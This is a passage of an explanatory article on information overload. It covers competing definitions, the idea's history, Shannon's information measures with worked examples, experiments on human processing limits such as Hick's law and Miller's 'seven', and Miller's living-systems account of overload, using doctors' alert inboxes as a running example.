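# Information overload: limits on processing capacity, the choice of what to process first, and models of decision making

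## What does information overload mean?

Information overload occurs when a person, a group or a market receives more inputs than it can process. An input is any message, signal or task that requires processing, such as an email, a change in a share price, a ringing phone or a stranger who wants directions. Processing capacity is the most information or work that an agent can handle in a given time. Psychologists have studied information overload since about 1960 and researchers in marketing and management since the 1970s, and economists have built limits on processing capacity into formal models of choice. In everyday speech the phrase means little more than "too much information", while researchers have used it in several, sometimes inconsistent, senses.

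Doctors' inboxes are an example of information overload. In many clinics, the electronic record system alerts the doctor when a test result comes back and sends many other kinds of notification too. In a focus group for *Understanding the management of electronic test result notifications in the outpatient setting*, one primary care doctor estimated receiving sixty to seventy alerts a day, each taking two to three minutes, with no time set aside for them. That adds two to three and a half hours to a day of appointments, and some colleagues came in at weekends. A doctor at another site counted 150 alerts on a fairly ordinary day, which would take at least five hours at the same pace.

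The load appears lighter in software logs. *Physician Stress During Electronic Health Record Inbox Work* cites a 2012 study of such logs, in which primary care doctors received an average of 56.4 alerts a day and spent an estimated 49 minutes on them, or about 52 seconds each. (A later study counted 77 notifications a day.) The logs may not include phone calls prompted by alerts, or people may overestimate the time that tiresome work takes. Either way, a doctor with no time set aside for alerts has to take it from patients, evenings or weekends. Another study cited in the paper found that 37% of inbox work was done outside working hours.

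### Inputs against capacity

The psychologists Milord and Perry wrote in 1977 that a system is overloaded once its input "exceeds the processing capacity of that system". Pernagallo and Torrisi (2019), in *A Theory of Information overload applied to perfectly efficient financial markets*, pick this out of many definitions as one that suits economics and finance. The "system" can be a doctor, a switchboard or a trading floor. The definition does not require overload to have any effect, such as mistakes or stress.

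In *The Experience of Living in Cities* (1970), the social psychologist Stanley Milgram described two ways a system can become overloaded. There may be too many inputs for it to cope with, or input B may arrive while it is still processing input A. In either case, the system must either process A and keep B waiting or drop one to process the other. Milgram went on to list the ways city dwellers adapt to overload.

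People can be overloaded for a minute or an hour even when their average load is well below capacity, if too much information arrives at once. A receptionist can easily handle ten phone calls spread over eight hours, but not ten calls in one minute, even if the phone is silent for the rest of the day. The harm depends largely on whether the later information can wait. An alert stays in a doctor's inbox until the doctor opens it, but a sentence spoken while the doctor is reading something else is lost.

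### Three meanings under one name

Researchers later defined information overload in many other ways. Eppler and Mengis (2003), in *A Framework for Information Overload Research in Organizations*, the working-paper version of a review they published in 2004, selected 97 of 548 articles from marketing, organisation science, accounting and management information systems, and sorted the definitions into seven groups. The definition they call classic goes back to Galbraith in 1974 and to Tushman and Nadler in 1978, who studied how organisations handle information. It says that overload occurs when information processing requirements exceed information processing capacities.

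This resembles Milord and Perry's definition, but it counts requirements, the information a person has to take in to complete a task, rather than all inputs. A doctor who receives 150 alerts may need only twelve of them to care for the day's patients. If the doctor could discard the other 138 without effort, Tushman and Nadler's inequality would not hold, and by their definition there would be no overload. But discarding an alert takes effort when the doctor has to open it to find out that it is useless. One doctor in the focus groups complained of such alerts, which doctors "really don't have any business seeing". Economic theory relies heavily on the assumption that an agent can disregard an input without effort, or *free ignoring*.

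Schick, Gordon and Haka, writing about accounting in 1990, defined overload as occurring when the demands on a person's time, for dealing with other people and for thinking, exceed the time available. This definition fits the doctors' complaint exactly, and it has the advantage that a researcher can observe the hours a person spends. The 2023 review *Dealing with information overload* uses a narrower definition, in which overload begins once information exceeds working memory, the short-term store in which the mind holds whatever it is using. That may suit a person reading a crowded screen, but not an inbox that fills up over a week, because the unread messages are not in anyone's memory.

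Other researchers include the consequences in the definition. For Schroder, Driver and Streufert (1967), a person is overloaded once further information reduces the amount they use in a decision. This happens at the top of an inverted U, where performance stops rising with more information and starts to fall. Eppler and Mengis treat this pattern as confirmed, though they also list researchers who disputed it. Speier and colleagues (1999) defined overload only by inputs and capacity, and predicted that decisions would then be likely to suffer. Roetzel (2019) made worse decisions part of the definition itself, so that overload occurs when the amount, complexity and contradictions of the information keep a person with scarce resources from reaching the best decision.

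Other definitions rest on how people feel. O'Reilly, in 1980, and others after him counted decision makers as overloaded when they themselves judged that they had more information than they could use efficiently. *Platform-based academic interaction and self-regulated learning in a WeChat-centered social media environment*, a recent article on students who use the Chinese messaging app WeChat, distinguishes overload from information anxiety, the worry that may follow. But it sets the threshold for overload at the student's *perceived* capacity, so its definition still depends partly on feeling. Even Milord and Perry, when they tried out overload tasks on sixty students, argued that experimenters should go by whether participants felt overloaded, not by how much they could take in and put out.

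"Information overload" can mean inputs that exceed capacity, worse decisions or a feeling of strain, and each can occur without the others. Suppose a doctor has time to read forty alerts a day and receives 150, with the urgent results listed first. The doctor reads the first forty and skips the rest, which are copies of letters. Inputs exceeded capacity, but no decision suffered and the doctor felt no strain. The next day the doctor easily reads all thirty alerts but worries all evening, having missed a result the month before. This is strain without excess inputs. On another day only ten alerts arrive, and one shows a slightly raised value that is unrelated to the patient's illness. The doctor investigates it and overlooks the real cause. The extra information made the decision worse, even though the doctor had time for thirty more alerts.

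The definition of overload a researcher adopts limits what the research can find. If overload means the point at which decisions get worse, then "overload makes decisions worse" is true by definition, and no experiment can count against it. *Information Overload in Emergency Medicine Physicians* cites a 2016 survey by the Chartered Institute of Management Accountants in which overload came out as the main contributor to poor business decisions worldwide. Unless the respondents understood overload independently of its effect on decisions, we learn almost nothing from that finding.

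Any test that relies on how people feel has a similar problem. Milgram's hypothesis was that city people keep strangers at a distance because they have adapted to an overload of contacts. McCauley (1970) discussed three studies of this idea in *A Test of the Urban Overload Hypothesis*. Suppose a researcher asks city people whether they feel overloaded, and they answer no. This counts against Milgram if overload is a feeling, but it may not if overload is a relation between inputs and capacity, since someone who has learned to ignore most passers-by can feel comfortable. Under that second definition, no survey of feelings could settle whether Milgram was right.

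Milord and Perry's definition is the best one to use because it describes a state and leaves its effects to be measured. Information overload in this sense can lead to bad decisions, distress, both or neither. Choice overload, the harm that may come from having too many options, is a separate concept.

### Where the idea came from

The German sociologist Georg Simmel described something close to information overload in a 1903 essay on the mental life of the metropolis. He argued that the city bombards its inhabitants with changing impressions, and that they protect themselves by responding more with intellect than emotion and by growing indifferent. According to the introduction to *The Metropolis and the Life of Spirit by Georg Simmel*, a new translation, the volume that first published the essay also included a backhanded criticism of him for writing about the subjective responses of city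 dwellers instead of about cities.

KMWorld's *Bringing on the info overload*, a trade magazine column, traces the history of the phrase "information overload". The earliest use of "sensory overload" that the columnist could find dates from a 1958 conference at Harvard Medical School. By then Simmel's essay had been available in English for eight years, and people were reading it alongside the new science of communication, which made it natural to picture the brain as one end of a telephone line. In 1960 the psychologist James G. Miller wrote of "information input overload" and looked for the same pattern of breakdown in everything from single cells to organisations. The political scientist Bertram Gross used "information overload" in his 1964 book *The Managing of Organizations*.

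Milgram came to the idea of overload through the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York, a case notorious for reports that neighbours had failed to help. *The Psychological Interface between Individuals and the City* recounts that he and Paul Hollander wrote about the murder in *The Nation* in 1964, arguing that "a calculated and strategic indifference" was unavoidable in city life. Six years later, Milgram used overload to explain this indifference. He also used it to link facts about a population, such as its size, to the experience of one person on the street.

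In the same year, Alvin Toffler's bestseller *Future Shock* made the phrase famous. Toffler warned that people whose "channel capacity" was exceeded would lose the ability to act rationally, and that sanity was at stake. KMWorld's columnist points out that Toffler took the vocabulary from communication engineering but used "information" to mean small intelligible facts about the world, which is not what engineers mean by it.

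Herbert Simon, who had long argued that economists overrate people's ability to calculate, treated information overload as a problem of allocating attention. In a 1971 essay on designing organisations for an information-rich world, he wrote that information consumes its recipients' attention, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Most of the resources a message uses are therefore its reader's. The laboratory's software uses almost nothing to send an alert, but the doctor spends a minute on it. Simon proposed measuring the attention a message uses by the time its recipient spends on it. He concluded that a new computer or department relieves the rest of an organisation only if it takes in more information than it sends out. Economists have mostly followed Simon in asking how to use scarce attention, rather than focusing on the breakdown that Toffler's readers feared.

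### Bits, entropy and channel capacity

Researchers who define overload by capacity have to measure capacity. Concluding from a drop in performance that inputs exceeded capacity is circular, because it assumes what needs to be shown. Researchers can avoid this by measuring what arrives and what gets through separately, in the same unit. Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, supplied such a unit in 1948, in a theory of communication meant for telephone and telegraph lines.

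The unit of information is the bit, which is the information gained by learning which of two equally likely possibilities is true. If an alert could be any of eight equally likely kinds, three yes-or-no questions can identify it by narrowing the possibilities from eight to four, then two, then one, so the alert carries $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. More generally, a message with probability $p$ carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so less likely messages carry more information.

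Entropy is the average of this quantity over everything that might arrive. For a variable $X$ that takes the value $x$ with probability $p(x)$,

$$H(X) = \sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 \frac{1}{p(x)}.$$

With eight equally likely kinds, each term is $\tfrac{1}{8} \times 3$ and the sum is 3 bits. Unequal odds bring the figure down. If nine test results in ten are normal, a normal result carries only 0.15 bits and an abnormal one 3.32, and the average is about 0.47. A batch of 150 such results, each independent of the others, carries about 70 bits, whereas 150 results that were as likely to be abnormal as normal would carry 150. The number of messages in an inbox is thus a poor guide to how much information it holds. (Some economists use natural logarithms, which give the answer in "nats"; one nat is about 1.44 bits.)

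Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another. Write $H(X \mid Y)$ for the uncertainty about $X$ that remains, on average, after someone has seen $Y$. Then

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y).$$

If $X$ is one of the eight kinds of alert and $Y$ is a note that narrows it to four, the uncertainty falls from 3 bits to 2, so the mutual information is 1 bit. Errors reduce mutual information. Suppose that results are normal or abnormal with equal probability, and that a hurried doctor misreads one in ten of each kind. The uncertainty is 1 bit before the doctor reads a result and 0.47 bits afterwards, so a reading conveys 0.53 bits on average. This is less than 0.9 bits, even though nine in ten readings are correct, because the doctor does not know *which* ones are wrong. Mutual information is zero when the two variables are independent, and it can never exceed the entropy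 of either one.

Channel capacity is the largest mutual information that a channel allows, over all the ways in which a sender might distribute the inputs $X$:

$$C = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y).$$

For the hurried reader, the even split is the best one, so $C$ is 0.53 bits per result. Shannon proved that some code can make errors as rare as one likes at any rate below $C$, but that no code can do so at rates above $C$. Reliably sending one of eight equally likely messages (3 bits) through a channel as error-prone as this reader therefore takes, on average, at least $3/0.53$, or about 5.7, uses of the channel, whatever the code.

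Multiplying a channel's capacity per use by the number of uses per second gives capacity as a rate, which makes Milord and Perry's definition exact. Suppose messages of 3 bits each arrive twice a second at a channel that can carry 5 bits a second. Six bits arrive every second, so at least one is lost whatever the receiver does. Pernagallo and Torrisi depict the human case as a cone. An agent perceives a great deal at the wide end but can process only what passes through the narrow end, which corresponds to the channel.

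The comparison between a person and a wire has limits. Bits don't measure importance. A report of cancer and a notice about the car park carry the same number of bits if they were equally probable, but some bits matter more than others because of the decisions that depend on them. Shannon's theorem also allows the sender and receiver to use very long codes and unlimited computation, which a doctor skimming an inbox can't do. And while a wire's capacity is fixed, Schroder and his colleagues held that a heavier load can raise a person's capacity, up to a point. Psychologists had to run experiments to test whether people have anything like a fixed limit in bits per second.

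## How much information can a person process?

A person can respond only so fast, hold only so much in mind and do only so many things at once. Psychologists have measured all of these limits, and in the early 1950s some hoped to reduce them to a single capacity in bits per second. Shannon's information theory was new, and it seemed to apply to any channel, including a person.

### Response speed and the Hick-Hyman law

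The British psychologist W. E. Hick published a well-known experiment on response speed in 1952. A participant watched ten lamps with a finger on each of ten keys, and pressed the matching key as soon as a lamp lit up. Hick varied the number of lamps in use from two to ten and lit them in random order. Reaction time rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of lamps, so each extra lamp added less delay than the one before. Because the lamps were equally likely to light, this logarithm was also the entropy of the signal.

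The American psychologist Ray Hyman tested in 1953 whether entropy was really what mattered. He raised or lowered it by changing the number of lights, by making some lights likelier than others, and by making the next light partly predictable from the last. Whichever method he used, average reaction times fell close to the same straight line:

$$RT = a + bH.$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the signal in bits, $a$ is the time a person needs when there is no uncertainty, and $b$ is the extra time for each bit. This is the Hick-Hyman law, often called Hick's law.

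Suppose that $a$ is 0.2 seconds and $b$ is 0.15 seconds per bit, which is close to what Hyman found for one participant. Two equally likely lamps carry 1 bit, so the predicted reaction time is 0.35 seconds. Four lamps give 0.5 seconds, eight give 0.65 and ten (3.32 bits) give 0.70. If one of two lamps lights up nine times in ten, the entropy falls to 0.47 bits and the predicted average reaction time to 0.27 seconds.

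Hick concluded that people gain information at a constant rate of about five bits per second. In the example above, ten lamps give 3.32 bits in 0.70 seconds, or 4.8 bits per second, but two lamps give only 2.9 bits per second because the fixed time $a$ takes up more of the total. Hick's rate is constant partly because he counted "no lamp has lit yet" as one more possibility, so that $n$ lamps carry $\log_2(n+1)$ bits. Two lamps then carry 1.58 bits and ten carry 3.46, which would take 0.32 and 0.69 seconds at five bits per second.

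His second experiment gave better evidence of a real limit. Participants faced all ten lamps and hurried, accepting more mistakes. Each response conveyed less information about which lamp had lit but took less time, and the rate stayed at about five bits per second.

### Judgment and memory

The psychologist George A. Miller reviewed a different kind of limit in his 1956 paper *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*. In the experiments on judgment, participants could take as long as they liked. Irwin Pollack, for example, played listeners one tone at a time and asked them to identify it by number. They never confused two or three tones and rarely confused four, but with five or more they often made mistakes. As Pollack increased the number of tones from two to fourteen, their entropy rose from 1 bit to 3.8 bits, but the mutual information between the tones and the listeners' answers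 levelled off at about 2.5 bits, which is enough to tell about six tones apart without error.

Spreading the tones over a much wider range of pitch made almost no difference. Listeners who could tell five high tones apart in one series and five low ones in another could not tell all ten apart when they heard them in a single series. Miller found similar limits for loudness (2.3 bits), the saltiness of water (1.9) and the position of a pointer on a line (3.25). The average across all the scales he had figures for was 2.6 bits, or between six and seven categories.

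People do much better with things that differ in several ways at once. Listeners who judged pitch and loudness together reached 3.1 bits, more than for either alone but less than the 4.8 bits the two separate limits add up to. When the sounds varied in six ways, the figure was 7.2 bits, or about 150 distinguishable sounds. Miller mentioned musicians with absolute pitch, who can identify fifty or sixty tones, and said he could not explain their ability. These figures are bits per judgment. Nobody timed the listeners, so the figures cannot be converted to bits per second or compared directly with Hick's five.

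Miller concluded that immediate memory is limited by the number of *chunks*, the familiar units into which a person groups the material, rather than by the number of bits. People can repeat back about seven decimal digits, which carry 3.3 bits each, or 23 bits in all. If memory held a fixed number of bits, people could repeat back 23 binary digits but only two or three words drawn at random from a list of a thousand, since each word carries about 10 bits. In fact they manage about nine binary digits (9 bits) and five words (50 bits).

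Learning can make chunks larger. Sidney Smith, a psychologist, practised translating groups of three binary digits into single digits from 0 to 7. He could remember twelve of these single digits, and so could repeat back 36 binary digits. Likewise, a chess master remembers a position as a few familiar configurations, while a beginner has to remember up to 32 separate pieces. Miller thought the number seven turned up in both judgment and memory by coincidence, although many readers have taken his title to mean that the mind has a single limit of about seven.

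Seven is too high an estimate for memory without rehearsal or help from long-term memory. According to *The Keyhole Effect* (2026), a paper on why chat windows suit data analysis badly, Nelson Cowan (2001) put the limit closer to four chunks after accounting for both. Someone who silently repeats a telephone number, or notices that part of it is a familiar year, can remember more digits than short-term memory could hold alone. Experimenters can prevent much of this by making people repeat an irrelevant word while they study the list.

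Researchers still disagree about whether working memory holds a fixed number of items. Paul Bays and Masud Husain (2008) found that people remembered the position of a coloured square less precisely when they had to remember two squares instead of one, even though two is well below the supposed limit of four. They argued that people spread a limited resource over everything they are trying to remember, instead of filling a fixed number of slots. On either view, a doctor who tries to keep ten patients' results in mind will lose some of them or remember them badly.

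### Two signals close together

Milgram's second kind of overload, in which input B arrives while a person is still processing input A, is easy to produce in a laboratory. A participant hears a tone and says whether it is high or low. Then a letter appears, and the participant presses one of two keys to identify it. Both tasks are easy. If the letter appears a second after the tone, the participant responds to it as fast as usual. If it appears a twentieth of a second after the tone, the response to the letter is noticeably slower, even though one task uses the ear and voice and the other uses the eye and hand. Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period.

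The British psychologist Alan Welford proposed in 1952 that people have a single channel for deciding how to respond to signals, so a second signal has to wait until they have dealt with the first. Harold Pashler reviewed the evidence in 1994 and concluded that the limit is narrower. People can perceive one signal while dealing with another, and can make one movement while starting on the next task, but they can choose only one response at a time.

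The theory makes exact predictions. Suppose that a task takes time $P$ to perceive the signal, $D$ to decide on a response and $M$ to make the movement, with subscripts 1 and 2 for the two tasks, and that the second signal arrives $t$ seconds after the first. The decision on the second task can't begin until the person has perceived the second signal and also finished deciding on the first. Measured from the second signal, the response therefore takes

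$$RT_2 = \max(P_2,\; P_1 + D_1 - t) + D_2 + M_2.$$

If $P$ and $M$ each take 0.1 seconds and $D$ takes 0.15 in both tasks, either task takes 0.35 seconds alone. When the two signals arrive together, the second response takes 0.5 seconds. It takes 0.45 seconds when the second signal follows the first by 0.05 seconds, and the delay disappears at gaps of 0.15 seconds or more.

The equation also predicts that making the letter faint, which lengthens $P_2$, will hardly delay the response at short gaps, because the person has to wait anyway. Making the choice of key harder lengthens $D_2$ and should delay the response by the full increase in $D_2$. Pashler and others found this pattern in many experiments, and it is the main evidence that the bottleneck lies in deciding.

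Practice can make it easier to do two tasks at once. Eric Schumacher and colleagues (2001) had people respond to visual signals by hand and to sounds by voice, and after a few sessions some participants did both together with almost no delay. But the tasks were simple and each signal always required the same response, unlike when a doctor takes a phone call while reading an unfamiliar test result.

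### Ten bits per second

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) revived the idea that people process information at one overall rate. Zheng and Meister reviewed measurements going back to the 1950s and concluded that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second, while the senses take in about a billion.

The typist is their main example. An advanced typist copies 120 words a minute, or two words a second. At five characters a word, this is ten keystrokes a second. There are 26 letters, so a keystroke might seem to carry $\log_2 26$, or 4.7 bits. But English is so predictable that Shannon estimated its entropy at only about 1 bit per character, so that

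$$2\ \tfrac{\text{words}}{\text{s}} \times 5\ \tfrac{\text{characters}}{\text{word}} \times 1\ \tfrac{\text{bit}}{\text{character}} = 10\ \tfrac{\text{bits}}{\text{s}}.$$

Meister told The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, that a typist could produce about a thousand different strings of letters in the next second, and $\log_2 1000$ is about 10. The calculation ignores how hard the typist strikes each key, because this doesn't affect the text. Zheng and Meister also point out that expert typists slow down drastically when they copy random letters. This is what one would expect if the limit were in bits, because 10 bits per second would allow only about two random letters a second.

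They treat other activities in the same way, including record performances in puzzle and memory contests.

| Activity | Basis of the figure | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 digits in 5 minutes | 4.9 |
| Pressing a key to match a lamp | Entropy of the lamps and reaction time | about 5 |
| Typing English | 10 characters a second at 1 bit each | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
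| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 226 bits in 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 characters a second at 1 bit each | 28 to 45 |
| Speaking, in 17 languages | Information per syllable times speed | 39 |

The figures depend heavily on what researchers count. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) cites the same 39 bits per second for the sounds of speech, but only about 13 for its words. For recognising objects, Zheng and Meister rely on a 1956 study in which people saw sixteen line drawings for half a second and most could name two. If each name is one of a thousand possible nouns, it carries 10 bits, and two names in half a second make 40 bits per second. With a vocabulary of a hundred nouns, the rate would be about 27. The estimate of 10 bits per second could therefore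 be several times too high or too low, as Zheng and Meister largely accept, but they argue that this hardly matters beside a hundred-million-fold gap.

One estimate for the senses starts from the cones, the light-sensitive cells used in daytime vision. A cone's voltage can vary over about 100 millivolts with about 1 millivolt of noise, and the signal can change about twenty times a second. Shannon's formula for a noisy channel then gives $20 \times \log_2(100^2)$, or about 270 bits per second. One eye has six million cones, which makes 1.6 billion bits per second. This is a capacity, so it isn't directly comparable with the figure for behaviour, which is a rate people actually reach. The circuits of the eye also compress the signal before it gets to the brain. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites an estimate of about ten million bits per second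 for what leaves the eye. The gap between the eye's output and behaviour is then smaller, but still a factor of about a million.

Zheng and Meister consider the gap unexplained. A single neuron can transmit about 10 bits per second, as much as the whole person, and the brain has billions of them. They suspect that the explanation is related to why thought is serial. As evidence that it is serial, they cite the psychological refractory period and note that people at a party can follow only one conversation and that chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time. Meister told Scientific American that the gap would be smaller if people could have a thousand thoughts in parallel.

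The main published objection came from the neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski, in a 2025 comment entitled *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*. As Xie and Alanwar summarise it, the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which uses most of the neurons in the central nervous system and accounts for most of the information a person processes. Someone walking over rough ground, for example, constantly adjusts dozens of muscles without thinking about it. Sauerbrei did call the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" (Case Western Reserve University, 2025, *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study*).

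The disagreement is partly about what to count. Zheng and Meister count only differences in behaviour that matter to the task, so they treat small variations in a typist's finger movements as noise. A walker's balance corrections are harder to dismiss, because without them the walker would fall. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, accepts the figure of 10 bits per second but interprets it as the rate at which people make high-level choices. Someone solving a Rubik's cube makes a few choices a second about which face to turn, and relies on trained movements, the sense of touch and the mechanics of the cube to carry out the turns. Others have adopted the estimate, including Cook (2026), who uses it in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons, and cell fate* to argue that a century of continuous learning would fill less than four gigabytes.

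The objection about movement matters little for information overload, because reading alerts, answering calls and comparing investments are deliberate tasks, and nobody in the exchange defends a rate much above a few tens of bits per second for these. But the estimates range from 5 to 40 bits per second, and an inbox that takes a doctor an hour at 40 would take a whole working day at 5. That range is too wide to show whether a given person is overloaded.

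### Is there a single capacity?

If people had one fixed capacity in bits per second, the slope $b$ in the Hick-Hyman law would reflect that capacity, and practice should not be able to reduce the slope to zero. G. H. Mowbray and M. V. Rhoades showed in 1959 that it can. One participant practised reacting to two and to four alternatives for tens of thousands of trials, and by the end reacted equally fast to both. Four alternatives carry one more bit than two, but that bit no longer added any reaction time. The slope was therefore zero and the rate it implied, $1/b$, was infinite, which cannot be a person's capacity.

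Sometimes people need little or no practice to respond as quickly to many possible signals as to a few. In an experiment J. A. Leonard published in 1959, participants rested their fingers on keys and pressed whichever one vibrated. They took about as long with eight possible keys as with two. Berryhill, Kveraga and colleagues report that the time people take to start moving their eyes towards a target also does not depend on the number of places where it might appear. In both cases, the link between signal and response is very direct. In Hick's experiment, participants had to work out which finger went with which lamp, and this step appears to account for much of the extra time they took when there were more lamps.

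Repetition also explains some of the slowing as lamps are added. People respond faster when the same signal comes twice in a row, which happens half the time with two lamps but only one time in eight with eight. If a repeated signal took 0.3 seconds and a new one 0.4, however many lamps there were, the average would be 0.35 seconds with two lamps and about 0.39 with eight. Adding lamps would then appear to slow people down even though it slowed neither kind of response. Sylvan Kornblum made this objection in 1969.

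Donald Laming, a British psychologist, raised a more basic objection in *Information Theory of Choice-Reaction Times* (1968). Shannon's capacity is the rate achievable with the best possible code and unlimited delay. Participants in a reaction-time experiment have neither, because they must respond to each signal as it comes.

Delay makes more efficient coding possible. If nine in ten test results are normal, each result carries 0.47 bits on average. A laboratory that reports every result immediately still has to send one yes-or-no signal, or 1 bit, for each. If it waits for two results, it can use one signal for the most common pair, both normal, and longer codes for the others, which reduces the average to about 0.65 bits per result. It can get close to 0.47 only by encoding results in long batches. Hick's participants had to respond to each lamp as it lit, so Shannon's theorem gives no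 reason to expect their reaction times to follow entropy.

Laming's model explains why reaction time often rises with entropy without assuming a channel that carries a fixed number of bits per second. In the model, people gather evidence about which signal has appeared until they are confident enough to respond. An unlikely signal needs more evidence to overcome the initial expectation of a different one, and the amount needed grows roughly with $\log(1/p)$, where $p$ is the signal's probability. Average reaction time therefore rises with entropy, or nearly so. The model explains Hyman's results with unequal probabilities at least as well as a fixed-capacity channel does. It can also account for the effects of practice, since a skilled person may gather evidence faster or need less of it.

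R. Duncan Luce, a mathematical psychologist, argued in 2003 that the judgments Miller reviewed also fit Shannon's theory poorly. The theory assumes that messages have no order or resemblance to one another, but tones can be ordered and some are more alike than others. A listener who misjudges a tone usually confuses it with one of its neighbours.

These objections count against a fixed human capacity in bits, but mutual information is still a good measure of how well someone performs a particular task. It takes account of both speed and mistakes. Engineers use a related figure to compare pointing devices. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, people using a mouse reached about 5 to 6 bits per second, while those using a headset that picks up electrical signals from the forehead reached 0.3 to 0.5. A comparison like this is fair because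 the task is the same and only the device changes.

Bits are a poor measure of workload, however. At 10 bits per second, a doctor could get through the earlier batch of 150 mostly normal test results, about 70 bits in all, in seven seconds. But the doctor has to open each alert, read it, recall the patient and decide whether to act, and in the software logs described earlier this took about 52 seconds an alert. Most of that time goes on work that the entropy of the result does not measure. Alerts per hour is a more useful measure of processing capacity for an inbox, given the kind of alert and the reader's experience.

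## What happens when inputs arrive faster than they can be processed?

James G. Miller (not the George Miller who wrote "The Magical Number Seven") argued that beyond a certain load, living things get less done than before and may eventually get nothing done at all. By contrast, a machine that stamps ten letters a minute keeps up that rate however many letters are waiting.

Miller and Miller (1992), in *Applications of Living Systems Theory*, describe a hypothesis in which a single channel's output goes through three stages as its input rises, with both measured in bits per second. Output at first rises almost as fast as input. It then falls behind and levels off at the channel's capacity, the point of input saturation. If input keeps rising, output drops towards zero, in what they call "breakdown or the confusional state". Shannon's theory gives a reason to expect the first two stages but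 not the third, because an ideal channel can leave out the excess and keep working at full capacity.

Miller expected the same curve in cells, people and organisations. By 1960 he had surveyed more than a thousand articles and found none that referred to work at another level, such as a study of nerve cells citing one on groups of people. He complained that researchers kept discovering the same phenomenon under different names. He thought this phenomenon could also explain some everyday mental disturbance.

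### Evidence from nerve cells to a stock exchange

Brock, Coombs and Eccles (1953) sent electrical pulses at increasing rates into a cat's motor neuron, a nerve cell that makes muscle contract. *A Revised Approach to the Problem of Information Overload* (Taylor, 1971), a review for Canada's Department of Communications, gives the stimulation rates and how often the cell fired. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

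| Pulses in per second | Cell fired on | Pulses out per second |
|---|---|---|
| 13, 20 and 28 | every pulse | 13, 20 and 28 |
| 42 | every second pulse | 21 |
| 61 | every third pulse | 20 |
| 91 | every fourth pulse | 23 |

Output fell when input rose above 28 pulses a second, but it then stayed between 20 and 23 a second instead of falling toward zero. A fixed recovery time is enough to produce this pattern. Suppose the cell cannot fire again until 34 milliseconds after it last fired. At 28 pulses a second, the pulses are 36 milliseconds apart, so the cell always recovers in time. At 42 they are 24 milliseconds apart, so the cell misses one and fires on the next, 48 milliseconds after it last fired. By the same rule, it fires on every third pulse at 61 a second and every fourth at 91. Under this rule, output falls only because the cell has to wait for the next pulse after it recovers.

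The experiment is also weak evidence about how cells process information. Brock and his colleagues sent the pulses backwards, up the fibre that normally carries signals away from the cell. A pulse travelling that way may die out where the thin fibre widens into the cell body, according to *Axon-somatic back-propagation in detailed models of spinal alpha motoneurons*. The missing pulses may therefore reflect the cell's shape rather than how it handles the signals it normally receives. A steady train of identical pulses also carries no information in Shannon's sense, because the next pulse is fully predictable. Miller got round this by assuming that bits rise in proportion to pulses. Taylor replied that any organism will fall behind if one unvarying signal comes fast enough, so a researcher could obtain Miller's curve from an input of zero bits.

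Miller's own experiments used a more suitable input. Participants watched a screen with eight vertical slots, where arrows appeared, each at one of eight angles. Each slot had its own eight buttons, and the participant pressed the one that matched the arrow's angle. An arrow carries 3 bits if all the angles are equally likely, so a single slot showing two arrows a second presents 6 bits per second. Miller put a person's capacity at between 6 and 40 bits per second.

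His collaborators ran related tests on single fibres from frogs' sciatic nerves, on the optic tracts of white rats, on groups of three people and on laboratory organisations of nine. In one such organisation, two teams of three watched different signals and relayed them to a second room, where two people passed them on to a ninth, who compared them and decided for everyone. Miller and Miller report that output rose, levelled off and fell towards zero at all five levels, and that capacity was lower at each higher level. Groups' lower capacity is unsurprising, because each relay takes time and can introduce mistakes.

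The falling part of the curve is harder to interpret. Miller's projector could run at up to 24 frames a second, which leaves at most 42 milliseconds for each frame. Taylor cites a 1963 study by Jane Mackworth in which people became much worse at recognising what they were shown when it appeared for less than 50 milliseconds. Nobody can press 24 correct buttons a second either. At the fastest speeds, then, the limits of eyes and fingers would make output collapse whether or not the mind could keep up.

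In a 1957 study, before Miller stated his hypothesis, Earl Alluisi, Paul Muller and Paul Fitts showed people numerals on a screen at a pace they could not slow down. They varied both the pace and the number of different numerals that might appear. As the pace rose, people made more errors, and the rate at which they transmitted information levelled off and then fell. Increasing the number of possible numerals, which also increases the bits per second, had a less obvious effect. Similarly, Quastler and Brabb (1956) found that the information content of strings of letters made little difference to experienced typists. If the limit were in bits, both ways of adding bits should impair performance equally, so these results suggest that signals per second matter more.

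A participant can also transmit fewer bits per second while giving more correct answers. Suppose eight numerals are equally likely to appear. At two numerals a second, a participant makes 5% errors, spread evenly over the other seven numerals. That is 1.9 correct answers and 5.1 bits of mutual information per second. At three a second, the errors rise to 30%. The participant now gives 2.1 correct answers a second but transmits only 3.8 bits, because each answer is much less reliable. Whether this counts as a fall in output depends on whether someone can easily check the answers afterwards.

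Miller's best-known case outside the laboratory came from Richard Meier, an urban planner who studied libraries and stock exchanges under heavy load. In 1962 Meier described how the American Stock Exchange's handling of information broke down in 1959 after orders suddenly quadrupled. Taylor, although critical of Miller's theory, took this as good evidence that overload happens in ordinary life. The breakdown shows that an organisation can fail under a sudden load, but it is a single case and does not show whether output followed the whole of Miller's curve.

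### Seven ways of adjusting

According to Miller, systems adopt "adjustment processes" as input nears their capacity, so their output declines gradually instead of collapsing at once. He distinguished seven of these processes, all of which can occur when a doctor manages an inbox.

| Process | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Leaves out some inputs because there is no time for them | The doctor misses the alerts that arrive during a busy hour |
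| Error | Processes inputs wrongly and does not correct the mistake | The doctor files an abnormal result as normal |
| Queuing | Keeps inputs waiting for a quieter time | The doctor leaves the afternoon's alerts until the evening |
| Filtering | Leaves out certain kinds of input | The doctor never opens copies of other clinics' letters |
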